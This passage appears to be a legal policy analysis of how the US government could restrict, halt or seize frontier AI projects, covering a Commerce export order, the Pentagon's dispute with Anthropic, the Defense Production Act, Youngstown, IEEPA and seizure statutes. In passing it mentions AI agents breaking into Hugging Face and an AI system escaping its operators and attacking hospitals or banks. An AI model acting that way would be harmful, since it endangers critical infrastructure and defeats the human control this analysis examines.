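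The government's best answer is probably that distillation through remote access can leak some of what makes a model valuable, even though the weights are not transferred. In distillation, a developer asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek do this to its models. The Harvard essay argues that if sharing object code is not a controlled release just because someone could reconstruct the source code, a chat with Fable should not be one just because someone could distill the model. That argument is good against a ban on ordinary users but weaker against a ban on customers caught copying a model at scale.

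A bill in Congress also weakens the government's case. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026 and which was still pending in June, would give Commerce power over foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that the department lacks that power now. This is weak evidence on its own, because legislators sometimes pass bills to clarify a power that already exists, but it is more persuasive alongside three opinions in which the bureau reached the same conclusion.

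The order was also far broader than its stated purpose. It used a rule about military intelligence in certain countries to impose a ban that covered ordinary foreigners, such as a dentist in Toronto. Mayer Brown accepts that foreign intelligence services might well want these models, but knows of no precedent for using that risk to control every foreigner everywhere.

Before the letter's text was public, Rozenshtein thought the legal basis was at least plausible, though he doubted it covered remote use. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". He also raised the First Amendment, because courts have treated published code as protected speech.

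Another statute might not have worked better. The Treasury has used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis of most US sanctions, to restrict some cloud services to Russia. But the act forbids controls on "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers.

### A lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Anthropic complied and negotiated, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June. Legion had built its legal software on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. It asked the judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction in the meantime, according to The Next Web (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion argued the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act and other laws allow.

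Export decisions are hard to challenge in court because Congress exempted most decisions under the Act from the general statute that lets people sue federal agencies. A challenger usually has to show that officials exceeded their legal powers or violated the Constitution. Legion never had to show either, because the government withdrew the order a week later and Legion dropped its suit once access returned, according to its lawyers in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). No judge ruled on whether the order was lawful, and Commerce could still send a similar one.

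Congress only asked questions during the 18 days. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans wrote to Lutnick (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether other models had the same abilities, and what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted. They also asked whether he had followed section 4817(b)(2)(B), which requires consultation between agencies and public notice before Commerce identifies a technology as subject to control. They gave him until 26 June to respond, and by then he was already letting some customers back.

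### The executive order ten days earlier

On 2 June President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, on promoting advanced AI innovation and security. It directed agencies to set up a voluntary system in which developers could share a model with the government for up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose trusted partners for early access. The order expressly avoided mandatory licensing. Axios reports that Sacks secured that provision because he thought licensing would let the largest laboratories capture their regulator.

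Ten days later, the Commerce Department required a licence for two models. This did not legally contradict the executive order, which had left Commerce's existing powers in place, but it changed what "voluntary" meant in practice. The American and British governments had both reviewed Fable before launch, as the think tank CEPA points out, and it still needed a licence. On the day Lutnick partly relented, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners at the government's request and described this as a short-term step.

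At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could get the next laboratory to come forward voluntarily. Kessler answered that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* had concluded in June that developers now needed the government's permission to release a frontier model. One order cannot establish that, but Kessler's answer suggests that he wanted companies to act as if it were true.

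### Could the same route stop training or internal use?

Commerce could not have used the June order to stop a training run. The order required a licence for exports, re-exports and "in-country transfers", which in the Regulations means a change of user or use within a foreign country. American engineers who train a model in an American data centre export nothing. Throughout the 18 days, the order allowed them to use Fable and Mythos and to train successor models. Anthropic could even have switched the computers that normally served Fable's customers to research.

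The order could hurt a project through its foreign staff. According to both Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay, weights probably count as technology, so letting a foreign researcher handle them would be a deemed export. The government's legal case was therefore strongest for restricting Anthropic's own foreign employees and weakest for restricting its customers. A broader letter might cover every checkpoint, along with training code and unpublished methods. Any researcher without citizenship or permanent residence would then need a licence to keep working, which would slow a laboratory that employed many of them. Rozenshtein warns that it could also lock out some of the people best able to fix a dangerous model.

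This would not stop an intelligence explosion. American researchers could carry on, and so could the AI agents working for them, because an agent running in an American data centre has no nationality. The models in METR's study and the model that contributed most to the attack on Hugging Face also had no public customers to cut off.

### What if Anthropic had refused?

Anthropic itself switched the models off after Lutnick's letter. The Commerce Department had no technical means of doing so, but it could threaten punishment. Under the Act, a person who wilfully breaks export law can face up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. Companies can also face large civil penalties and lose the right to export entirely.

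Those penalties come after an investigation and perhaps a trial, while the model stays online. Anthropic would have had a serious defence, because the bureau's own three opinions supported it. But after the letter, its executives could hardly claim they hadn't known the government's position, and they risked prison if they were wrong about the law. The company had also filed confidentially to go public only weeks before, at a valuation of more than $900 billion, and few investors would have welcomed a criminal case.

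Partial compliance would have been almost as risky. Anthropic could have blocked foreign internet addresses and asked users to declare their nationality, but some foreigners would have got through, and the government could have treated each one's access as a violation.

Officials would have needed outside help to stop a defiant company the same day. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sold access to Fable through their cloud services, and Commerce could have sent each of them an is-informed letter. They would probably have obeyed, because they do business in almost every country and depend on their export rights. That would have stopped their sales of Fable to foreign customers, but Anthropic's direct service would have kept running until a court or a data-centre operator intervened.

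## The Pentagon's threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic

Four months before the export order, Anthropic refused a demand from the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by threatening to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply its model on the Pentagon's terms. That is nearly the opposite of stopping an AI project, but the same Act gives the president power over chips and data centres, which a government might try to use to halt a training run.

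### The ultimatum

In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of Anthropic models for national security work. The contract terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human control. That autumn the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI enabled forms of surveillance that existing law did not address.

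Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. He said that if Anthropic refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, its contractors and other agencies. The department might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

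Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the supply chain designation and barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to the military. He never invoked the Defense Production Act.

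Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic came closer to stopping the company than anything else in the dispute. Amazon and Google supply much of the computing power that Anthropic uses, and both are defence contractors. If the Pentagon had enforced the ban literally, Anthropic could have lost the machines it trains on. A judge later held that Hegseth had no statutory authority for the ban.

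### Two designations, two courts

The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic under two statutes in early March, and Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts on 9 March. One statute, section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a national security system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains.

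In California, Judge Rita Lin first ruled for Anthropic on 26 March, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026), and on 27 August she gave final judgment in its favour on almost all its claims. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum, which officials had written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. They had also abandoned their main argument, that Anthropic had a back door into Claude after delivery. Their remaining argument was that the government had lost trust in Anthropic because the company criticised it in the press. Lin found that the government had retaliated against protected speech, denied Anthropic a fair process and misused section 3252. She also pointed out that Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act implied that Anthropic was essential to national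 security, which was hard to reconcile with calling it a danger.

Anthropic has so far lost in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. On 8 April the court declined to suspend the FASCSA designation while the case continued. The judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering in military purchasing during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one.

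The majority held that FASCSA does not require malice, so the Pentagon could exclude a supplier whose product might fail when soldiers needed it. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government's evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had once objected that a possible operation would break its terms of use. This evidence is fairly thin. Lin had found that the refusals happened because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The department had also skipped steps that FASCSA requires before a designation, but the majority considered the error harmless. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the statute requires malicious intent.

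On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by early December, and until it does, the FASCSA designation stands despite the California ruling. Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*).

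### What the Act contains

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950 with seven titles, of which three remain, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). One of the lapsed titles let the president requisition private property.

Title I contains the priorities and allocations powers. Under the priorities power, an official attaches a rating to a contract, and the supplier must accept the work and do it before any unrated work. Agencies routinely use this power for defence purchases, including software. The allocations power covers "materials, services, and facilities". The government used it in the Korean War to ration aluminium and copper between military and civilian producers, but has rarely used it since.

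Title I also requires a finding of scarcity before the president can control the general distribution of a material in the marketplace. The president must find that the material is "scarce and critical" and essential to national defence, and that the country cannot meet its defence needs without disrupting the civilian market badly enough to cause real hardship. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes this as a requirement for using Title I at all, which is broader than the Act's wording.

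Under Title III, the government uses loans, loan guarantees, grants, and purchase commitments, rather than orders, to get industry to build capacity the military needs. In April 2026, for example, Trump used Title III to support natural gas infrastructure. The government can use it to speed up an AI project by paying for chip factories or power plants, but it has no obvious use in stopping one.

Title VII contains definitions and several separate powers, including the power to demand information from companies. It also lets the president approve voluntary agreements between competitors that antitrust law might otherwise forbid. Trump recently used this provision to let munitions makers work together, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry*. The provision might also protect AI developers that agreed to slow down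 together, as Amodei has asked them to do, but it could not force a company to join.

### Existing products and new ones

Hegseth did not say exactly what he would order Anthropic to provide. Rozenshtein's *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026), published the day after the ultimatum, distinguished two possible orders that raise different legal questions.

If the Pentagon wanted the same Claude without the contractual restrictions, the government could argue that it was ordering an existing product on new terms, since the model's weights and abilities would not change. Anthropic could answer that the restrictions are part of the service and that it sells no one an unrestricted Claude. The regulations partly help Anthropic, because a supplier can normally reject an order from a buyer who will not accept its usual terms. But the Commerce Department can override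 that rule, and the allocations power lets the president set conditions. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of these powers arguably favours the government. The later court record also favours the government on one point. Lin found that the restrictions on Claude Gov were purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them, so the Pentagon could have had what it wanted without any engineer changing the model.

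Alternatively, the Pentagon might have wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude to stop resisting certain tasks. A retrained model looks much more like a new product. Some agencies, including the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), believe the Act can force a company to make things it doesn't ordinarily make. James Baker, a former chief judge of the Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, argues that Congress would have needed to grant that power clearly. By default, the regulations also let a company reject an order for an item it does not supply.

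Courts might also be reluctant, because under the major questions doctrine they expect clear language from Congress before they accept that an agency has a vast new power. The FBI had trouble when it tried to compel Apple to write software to unlock iPhones. One magistrate judge refused because Congress had chosen not to grant that authority. The FBI was relying on a weaker statute, whereas the Defense Production Act expressly allows compulsion. But forced retraining might also violate the First Amendment if decisions about how to train a model count as speech.

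An order to hand over an existing model is also easier to enforce than an order to build something new. A company can hand over a model in hours, and officials can easily tell whether it has done so. Engineers ordered to build something they object to can work slowly or badly, and it would be hard to prove in court that they did so on purpose.

### Could the Act make a company stop?

An order to stop training asks for no product at all, so the priorities power does not obviously help. The allocations power is more promising, because the government could direct the run's chips elsewhere. The legal argument needs four premises:

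1. Chips, data centres and rented computing are "materials, services, and facilities".
2. Moving them away from the run would promote the national defence.
3. The power to allocate something includes the power to take it away from a particular user.
4. The president can satisfy the Act's condition about scarcity, or avoid it.

Few lawyers would dispute that chips are materials, that data centres are facilities, and that renting out computing time is a service.

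The link to national defence is also fairly easy to make, because the Act's definition covers homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure as well as military programmes. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, officials could plausibly say that a model with similar abilities threatened important computer networks. This would be harder to argue about a project that was improving very quickly but had not yet harmed anyone. But Title I leaves the judgment to the president, who can act as he "shall deem necessary or appropriate", and courts usually defer to presidents on such questions.

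The main question is whether "allocate" can mean "take away." The text supports the government, since it lets the president allocate "in such manner, upon such conditions, and to such extent" as he chooses. The Commerce Department's regulations go further, providing for directives that can require a company to stop or reduce production of an item, forbid it to use particular facilities, or divert those facilities to another purpose. Read literally, that covers an order to end a training run.

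This reading also has some historical support. In October 1942 the War Production Board ordered nonessential gold mines to close under an earlier wartime law with similar language about allocation. It wanted the miners and equipment for copper and other metals the war effort needed. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958) that the government owed the mine owners no compensation. In April 2020 FEMA used the allocations power in the current Act to hold back exports of masks and gloves.

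However, in both cases the government wanted the resources for somebody else. Copper mines needed workers and American hospitals needed masks. An order that left thousands of chips idle would allocate them to nobody, and a court could reasonably conclude that it was simply a ban. The government could try to avoid this by putting the chips to real use, such as testing safeguards or looking for security flaws in public infrastructure. The training run would then stop because its machines were busy, but only for as long as the government could keep them busy, and the developer would argue that the new work was an excuse.

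The condition about scarcity causes a similar problem. AI chips may well be scarce, but the president would have to find that the country's defence needs for them were going unmet, and a government that wants to stop a run may not need any chips. Officials could avoid having to make this finding by addressing the order to one developer or one cloud company, because that would not control the "general distribution" of chips. But the regulations restrict allocations to cases where priority orders could not meet defence needs or would severely disrupt the economy. They also say that no company should have to give up a disproportionate share of the civilian market, and an order that took one developer's entire cluster would probably break that rule. The executive branch wrote these regulations and can change them, although doing so during an emergency would invite a lawsuit.

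Officials could also try to attach conditions to the chips a developer keeps, such as letting it use a cluster only if it did no automated AI research there, or only if government inspectors were present. The Act's words "upon such conditions" seem to allow this. But a president who used such conditions to set safety rules for the whole industry would be creating a licensing system that Congress has never approved, and the major questions doctrine is meant to block that kind of claim to power. Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court recently used the doctrine to strike down most of Trump's emergency tariffs.

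A temporary order that moved computing power to a genuine defence use seems defensible. An order that openly used the allocations power to shut down a run seems more likely to fail than succeed, though the text and regulations support it enough that a government might try it. The result could also depend on which judges heard the case. Lin examined officials' words and actions and decided that their stated reason was not the real one. On much the same facts, the D.C. Circuit majority asked whether the secretary's concern was reasonable and resolved doubts about the statute in the government's favour.

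### How such an order would work

The government might get further by using the priorities power to order computing time from cloud companies. These companies already sell computing time, so they could not claim that the government wanted a new product. If the Pentagon placed a large enough rated order, the cloud company would have to serve it first, and a training run on the same machines might have to wait. The government would have to pay a lot for the capacity and would need enough work to fill it. This approach would not work against a developer that owned its data centres and did not rent them out.

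Cloud companies would have little reason to resist an order to cut off a developer. The Act protects a company from damages when obeying an order makes it break a contract, even if a court later rules the order invalid.

The developer has more reason to fight, and a wilful violation of Title I carries up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine, much lighter criminal penalties than those for breaking export law. Rozenshtein, drawing on Charlie Bullock, expects that a company would comply under protest and ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which judges can sometimes grant within days. The run would probably stop while the court decided. If the developer kept its checkpoints and won, it could restart having lost little progress.

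An allocation order has a weaker precedent than the June export order but reaches further. It could stop domestic training and internal use, because both need chips.

Hegseth's threat also showed that the Act can be useful to officials who never invoke it. Baker observes that the mere possibility of using a legal power sometimes gives the government enough leverage. By the time of the ultimatum, other AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and xAI had also accepted them for classified work. The threat failed against Anthropic, perhaps because the company thought it could win in court or that customers would respect its refusal.

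### The 2023 reporting rule

Officials would need to know where a run was before they could divert computing power from it. For just over a year, the government used the Defense Production Act to get this information.

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which used the information-gathering power in Title VII of the Act. Companies had to report when they were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 (100 trillion trillion) calculations. They also had to report who held the model's weights, how they protected them, and what their safety tests had found. Anyone with a very large computing cluster had to report its location and size. The Commerce Department proposed a regulation in September 2024 to make the reports quarterly, but never finalised it. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

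Critics, including many Republicans, argued that Biden had exceeded his authority. The relevant section lets the president collect information he needs to administer the Act, which Congress wrote to help industry produce things for national defence. The critics said that demanding safety test results had little to do with production, and that Biden was using an information request as a pretext to regulate AI when there was no emergency or shortage.

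Supporters pointed out that the same section expressly allows studies of whether American industry can support national defence. The military was already buying AI, so the government had an interest in knowing which companies could build advanced models and how reliable and secure those models were. Supporters could add that a duty to report does not prohibit any activity. This argument seems stronger for information about training runs and computing clusters than for test results on, say, biological weapons, which the government wanted mainly to learn about danger. But even those results are relevant to whether the military can rely on a model. No court ruled on the question before Trump revoked the order.

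A president could probably issue a similar order again without new legislation. Title VII also allows officials to inspect companies' records and premises, which might help them check whether a developer had secretly restarted a run, but it would not give them the power to stop one. Rozenshtein finds it somewhat ironic that Republicans called a reporting requirement "overreach" and a Republican administration then threatened to use the far more coercive Title I.

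### When the Act expires

Most of the Act is temporary and lapses unless Congress renews it. Those parts were due to lapse on 30 September 2026, but a short-term funding law extended them to 11 December, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026) reports that the House approved the Senate's version of the law by 370 votes to 48. The National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026) reports that Trump signed it on 2 September.

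Title I and the information-gathering power will therefore lapse on 11 December 2026 unless Congress acts again. The Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) describes several ways Congress could deal with the expiring laws, including a large year-end package or another short extension into early 2027. A permanent lapse is unlikely, since Congress has renewed the Act at least 53 times since 1950. But it lapsed for several weeks in late 2025 and for ten months in 1990 and 1991. If an AI emergency happened during such a gap, the president could not use any of the allocation arguments. The provisions on voluntary agreements and protection from damages have no expiry date.

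### Limiting Title I to declared emergencies

A House bill, H.R. 7688, would renew the Act until 30 September 2031 and limit when a president could use Title I. At present, a president need only decide that national defence requires it and, where required, make the finding about scarcity. The bill would allow its use only to deal with a national emergency the president had declared, a natural disaster declared under the main federal disaster law, or a public health emergency determined by the health secretary. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41–0 in April 2026, but nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate by mid-August, according to the Congressional Research Service.

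Under the bill, a president who wanted to divert chips from an AI project would first have to declare a national emergency or connect the order to one already in force. A president can declare an emergency quickly, by signing a document, and several have kept emergencies in force for years, including one on cyberattacks that President Obama declared in 2015. The bill would do more to limit threats made in private. Hegseth had no declared emergency to point to when he gave Amodei three days to agree, and under the bill he could not have used Title I until the president had publicly declared one or tied the order to an existing one.

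## The 1952 steel seizure and what a president can order without Congress

If no statute let a president stop or seize an AI laboratory, he might claim inherent constitutional power to do so, as President Truman did when he seized the steel mills in 1952, during the Korean War. American courts still judge such claims by the case that followed, Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer.

### Truman and the steel mills

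In late 1951 the steel companies and their workers' union disagreed over a new contract. Federal mediators and a wage board failed to settle the dispute, and the union called a nationwide strike for 12:01 a.m. on 9 April 1952. Truman believed a stoppage would endanger the war effort, because nearly all weapons needed steel. A few hours before the deadline, he ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them running.

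Sawyer told the president of each company to keep running it as operating manager for the United States, under Sawyer's regulations. Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning and again 12 days later, but Congress did nothing. The companies obeyed under protest and sued.

Truman's lawyers argued that his constitutional roles as chief executive and commander in chief, rather than any statute, gave him "inherent power" to avert a national catastrophe. A district judge rejected this on 30 April and ordered Sawyer to end the seizure, but an appeals court suspended the order the same day. On 2 June, the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952).

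Justice Hugo Black, writing for the majority, held that a president's power to issue such an order must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. Two statutes let the president take private property on certain conditions. The government admitted that it had not met those conditions, and called the procedure in one of the statutes, the Defense Production Act, "much too cumbersome" for the crisis. In 1947 Congress had voted down a proposal to let presidents seize plants to end labour disputes. Black thought the order amounted to lawmaking, which the Constitution leaves to Congress. He also held that Truman's power as commander in chief did not entitle him to take over factories at home.

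### Jackson's three categories

Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result but wrote separately, and lawyers now cite his opinion more often than Black's. He sorted presidential actions by how they relate to the will of Congress:

1. When Congress has authorised the action, expressly or by implication, the president's power is at its greatest.
2. When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president acts in a "zone of twilight" and has to rely on his own constitutional powers, which may overlap with those of Congress.
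3. When the action conflicts with what Congress wants, his power is at its "lowest ebb". A court can uphold it only by finding that Congress has no say in the matter.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category because Congress had passed laws on when the government could take over plants and Truman had followed none of them.

An order to close or seize an AI laboratory could fall into any of Jackson's three categories. The Commerce Department cited a statute for its June export order, which would put the order in the first. Jackson wrote that a seizure under an act of Congress would enjoy "the strongest of presumptions", but a president gets that benefit only if the statute covers the order. Lawyers would argue over the statute's wording, as they did over whether Fable was "technology".

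A president who ordered a laboratory to halt a run might claim Jackson's second category, because Congress has passed no general law on AI. Jackson thought events usually decide these cases more than legal theory does, so the president's position would be strongest if the laboratory's agents were attacking hospitals or banks at that moment. Jackson was willing to give presidents wide latitude to use force against foreign threats, but he objected when Truman turned that power inward over a lawful economic dispute. An AI system that has escaped its operators is neither a foreign threat nor a lawful economic dispute, so his opinion gives little guidance on it.

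Seizing the laboratory would be harder to defend than closing it, because Congress has passed laws that set conditions on seizures. A president who ignored those conditions would be in much the same position as Truman. A president today would also have fewer statutes to choose from than Truman did, because Congress let the Defense Production Act's requisition title expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog.

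Pending bills could also affect which category a president's order falls into. A bill that never reaches a vote is weak evidence of what Congress wants. But if Congress voted down the AI Kill Switch Act, a laboratory's lawyers could cite that vote against the order, as Black cited the 1947 vote.

### Declaring an emergency

Presidents rarely need to claim inherent power, because many statutes give them extra powers once they declare a national emergency. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 sets the procedure. The president signs a declaration and names the statutes he intends to use, and the declaration lapses after a year unless he renews it. The Act does not define an emergency and grants no powers itself. Congress can end an emergency only by passing a law, which the president can veto.

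The president would most likely cite the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which has two main limits. The president must identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to the country's security, foreign policy or economy that comes wholly or largely from abroad. He can then act only on property in which a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest".

Within those limits, the Act gives him broad powers that he can use quickly. He can prohibit people from using or transferring property, and can block it while officials investigate. Under the U.S. Code, he can also demand complete records under oath, which might help officials find an AI run. But he cannot normally take ownership of property, because the Act allows confiscation only when the United States is fighting or has been attacked from abroad, and only from foreigners involved in the hostilities.

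A training run in Texas that is progressing alarmingly fast is mostly a domestic threat. A president could point to foreign spies who want the weights, and courts have seldom questioned such findings. But he would probably have to declare a new emergency, because the U.S. Code requires a new declaration before emergency powers can be used against a new threat. He could not simply extend the 2015 emergency on foreign cyberattacks to an American company's research.

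*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* listed IEEPA among the most promising laws for overseeing AI. It came out before the Supreme Court ruled on the Act's scope.

### The tariff ruling

In 2025 President Trump declared emergencies over drug smuggling and trade deficits, then used IEEPA to impose tariffs on imports from almost every country. The total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145% at one point. Several small businesses and 12 states sued. On 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs.

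The government had relied on the president's power to "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Act lists nine things the president may do, and raising revenue is not one of them. When Congress lets a president set tariffs, it uses words such as "duty" and usually limits the rate or the duration. In almost 50 years, no president had read the Act as allowing tariffs. The same sentence of the Act covers exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax, so reading "regulate" as a power to tax would make part of the Act unconstitutional.

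Only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined Roberts in relying on the major questions doctrine as well. The government had argued that the doctrine should not apply to emergency statutes, because Congress writes them broadly on purpose. Roberts disagreed, quoting Jackson's warning from the steel case that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies" and noting that dozens of emergencies under the Act are still in force, including the first, which dates from the Iranian hostage crisis. The other three justices in the majority thought an ordinary reading of the Act was enough. But the Court had already rejected almost the same argument for exempting emergency statutes in 2023, when it ruled against the Biden administration's use of an emergency law to cancel student loans, so the argument would probably fail for AI too.

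The tariff ruling is less of an obstacle to a stop order than to a tax. The Act lets the president "prohibit" the "use" of property, and Roberts gave blocking imports and prohibiting transactions as ordinary examples of what the Act allows. An order forbidding a laboratory to use certain chips would rest on the words "prohibit" and "use".

However, Roberts also described the Act's powers as ways of sanctioning foreigners or controlling Americans engaged in foreign commerce. An American company doing research in its own building is neither foreign nor engaged in foreign commerce. The company could add that no president has used the Act to stop domestic research, much as the tariff challengers pointed to the lack of precedent for tariffs.

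The ruling may help the government a little under other laws. Roberts contrasted IEEPA with a trade statute that lets the president take whatever action "he deems necessary" to adjust imports. Title I of the Defense Production Act has similar language, so the government could cite that contrast to defend an order to reallocate chips.

Predicting a vote on an AI case from the tariff vote would be risky. Gorsuch pointed out that Elena Kagan and Sonia Sotomayor, two of the three justices who did not rely on the doctrine, had previously read broad health and safety laws generously in disputes over vaccines and evictions. The three dissenters would have upheld the tariffs. An order that rested on both safety and a foreign threat might win support from either group.

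### Closing communications

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close or take over communications facilities. The University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law calls it "little used and largely forgotten".

JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) describes this section's powers as available in "wartime" or a "national emergency", but the U.S. Code sets different conditions for radio and wired networks. The president can close radio stations in any national emergency he proclaims, but he can close wired facilities only after proclaiming a war or threat of war involving the United States. Data centres exchange data mainly over cables, so the stricter condition would normally apply to them.

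If a president proclaimed a threat of war with China, for example, he could probably order network companies to cut a laboratory's connections, but he would struggle to shut down its computers. The Communications Act defines wire communication to include equipment "incidental" to transmission, which fits a network switch much better than thousands of chips training a model. Cutting the connections might not stop the training, since OpenAI's experience suggests that a run can continue without the internet.

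The powers over wired facilities end within six months after the war or threat ends. Congress can end them sooner by a resolution that the president cannot veto, although the Supreme Court's 1983 decision in *INS v. Chadha* makes that check legally doubtful. A company that disobeys faces a criminal fine of up to $5,000. Individuals face up to a year in prison, or up to 20 years if they meant to injure the United States or help a foreign country.

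### Taking plants that refuse military orders

Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948 is one of the laws whose conditions Truman had not met. It is still in force and appears in an official copy of the U.S. Code dated April 2026, under the title *Utilization of industry*. It lets the president order goods for the armed forces from any company that can make them or could readily convert its plant to do so. If the company refuses or fails to deliver, the president can immediately take over its plant and run it to produce those goods. The government must pay a fair rent. Anyone who wilfully refuses can go to prison for up to three years.

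Congress must already have authorised buying the goods exclusively for the armed forces. For an order above $25 million, the president must notify the Armed Services Committees of both chambers and wait 60 days while Congress is in session. Either chamber can block the order during that period by passing a resolution. *Chadha* probably makes this one-chamber veto unconstitutional, but the waiting period might still apply.

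A similar law, the U.S. Code's *Industrial mobilization* section, applies in war or when war is imminent. It lets officials take a plant that refuses to make arms or other necessary military supplies, with no spending threshold or waiting period. Again, they owe a fair rental.

Presidents have used this kind of power before. *Ken-Rad Tube & Lamp Corp., Owensboro, Ky. v. Badeau*, a 1944 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky, quotes a presidential order concerning a Kentucky radio tube maker's plants during a labour dispute. The order cited both a 1940 draft law and the president's constitutional powers.

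Section 18 would have been more useful to Defense Secretary Hegseth than to an official who wanted to halt a run. Hegseth could have placed an order for Claude without restrictions, then threatened to seize Anthropic's facilities if the company refused. He would still have had to show that a model counts as "articles or materials". Anthropic also relies heavily on other companies' computers, so it might have had few facilities to seize.

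To stop an AI project by seizing it under the statute, a president would have to order a military product that the project then refused to supply. Once they held the plant, officials could end the run by giving the machines other work. But the statute lets them operate the plant only to produce what the military ordered, and it does not mention intellectual property such as model weights.

### How quickly a court could act

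A court can rule against the government within weeks. In March 2026, Judge Lin first ruled against the Pentagon's measures 17 days after Anthropic sued. But the government can appeal and ask a higher court to keep its order in force during the appeal.

In both of the main cases, the president's action stayed in effect after lower courts ruled against it. Truman's lawyers lost in the district court 22 days after the seizure, but the mills remained under government control until the Supreme Court ruled, 55 days after the seizure. The tariffs lasted much longer. Two courts ruled against them in 2025, but both decisions were on hold until the Supreme Court ruled (Congressional Research Service, 2026), so importers kept paying.

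A delay of this kind would hurt an AI laboratory more than it hurt the steel companies, whose mills kept making steel. A laboratory with a halted run would lose ground to competitors every week. Its lawyers could argue, as the Supreme Court agreed in the steel case, that seizing a working business causes damage that may be impossible to measure, so money paid later is a poor substitute for an immediate court order. The government would reply that an escaped AI system could do irreversible damage. A judge with a few days to decide, and perhaps classified evidence, might well hesitate to let the run resume.

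### What the government would owe

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. If it seized a data centre, it would owe at least rent. Under Section 706, the president sets the amount, and an owner who disagrees gets 75% of it and can sue for more.

A court could start from the market price of renting chips, but half-trained frontier models have no market price because nobody sells them. Should the government pay what the run cost, what the finished model might have earned, or nothing if it considers the system too dangerous to use?

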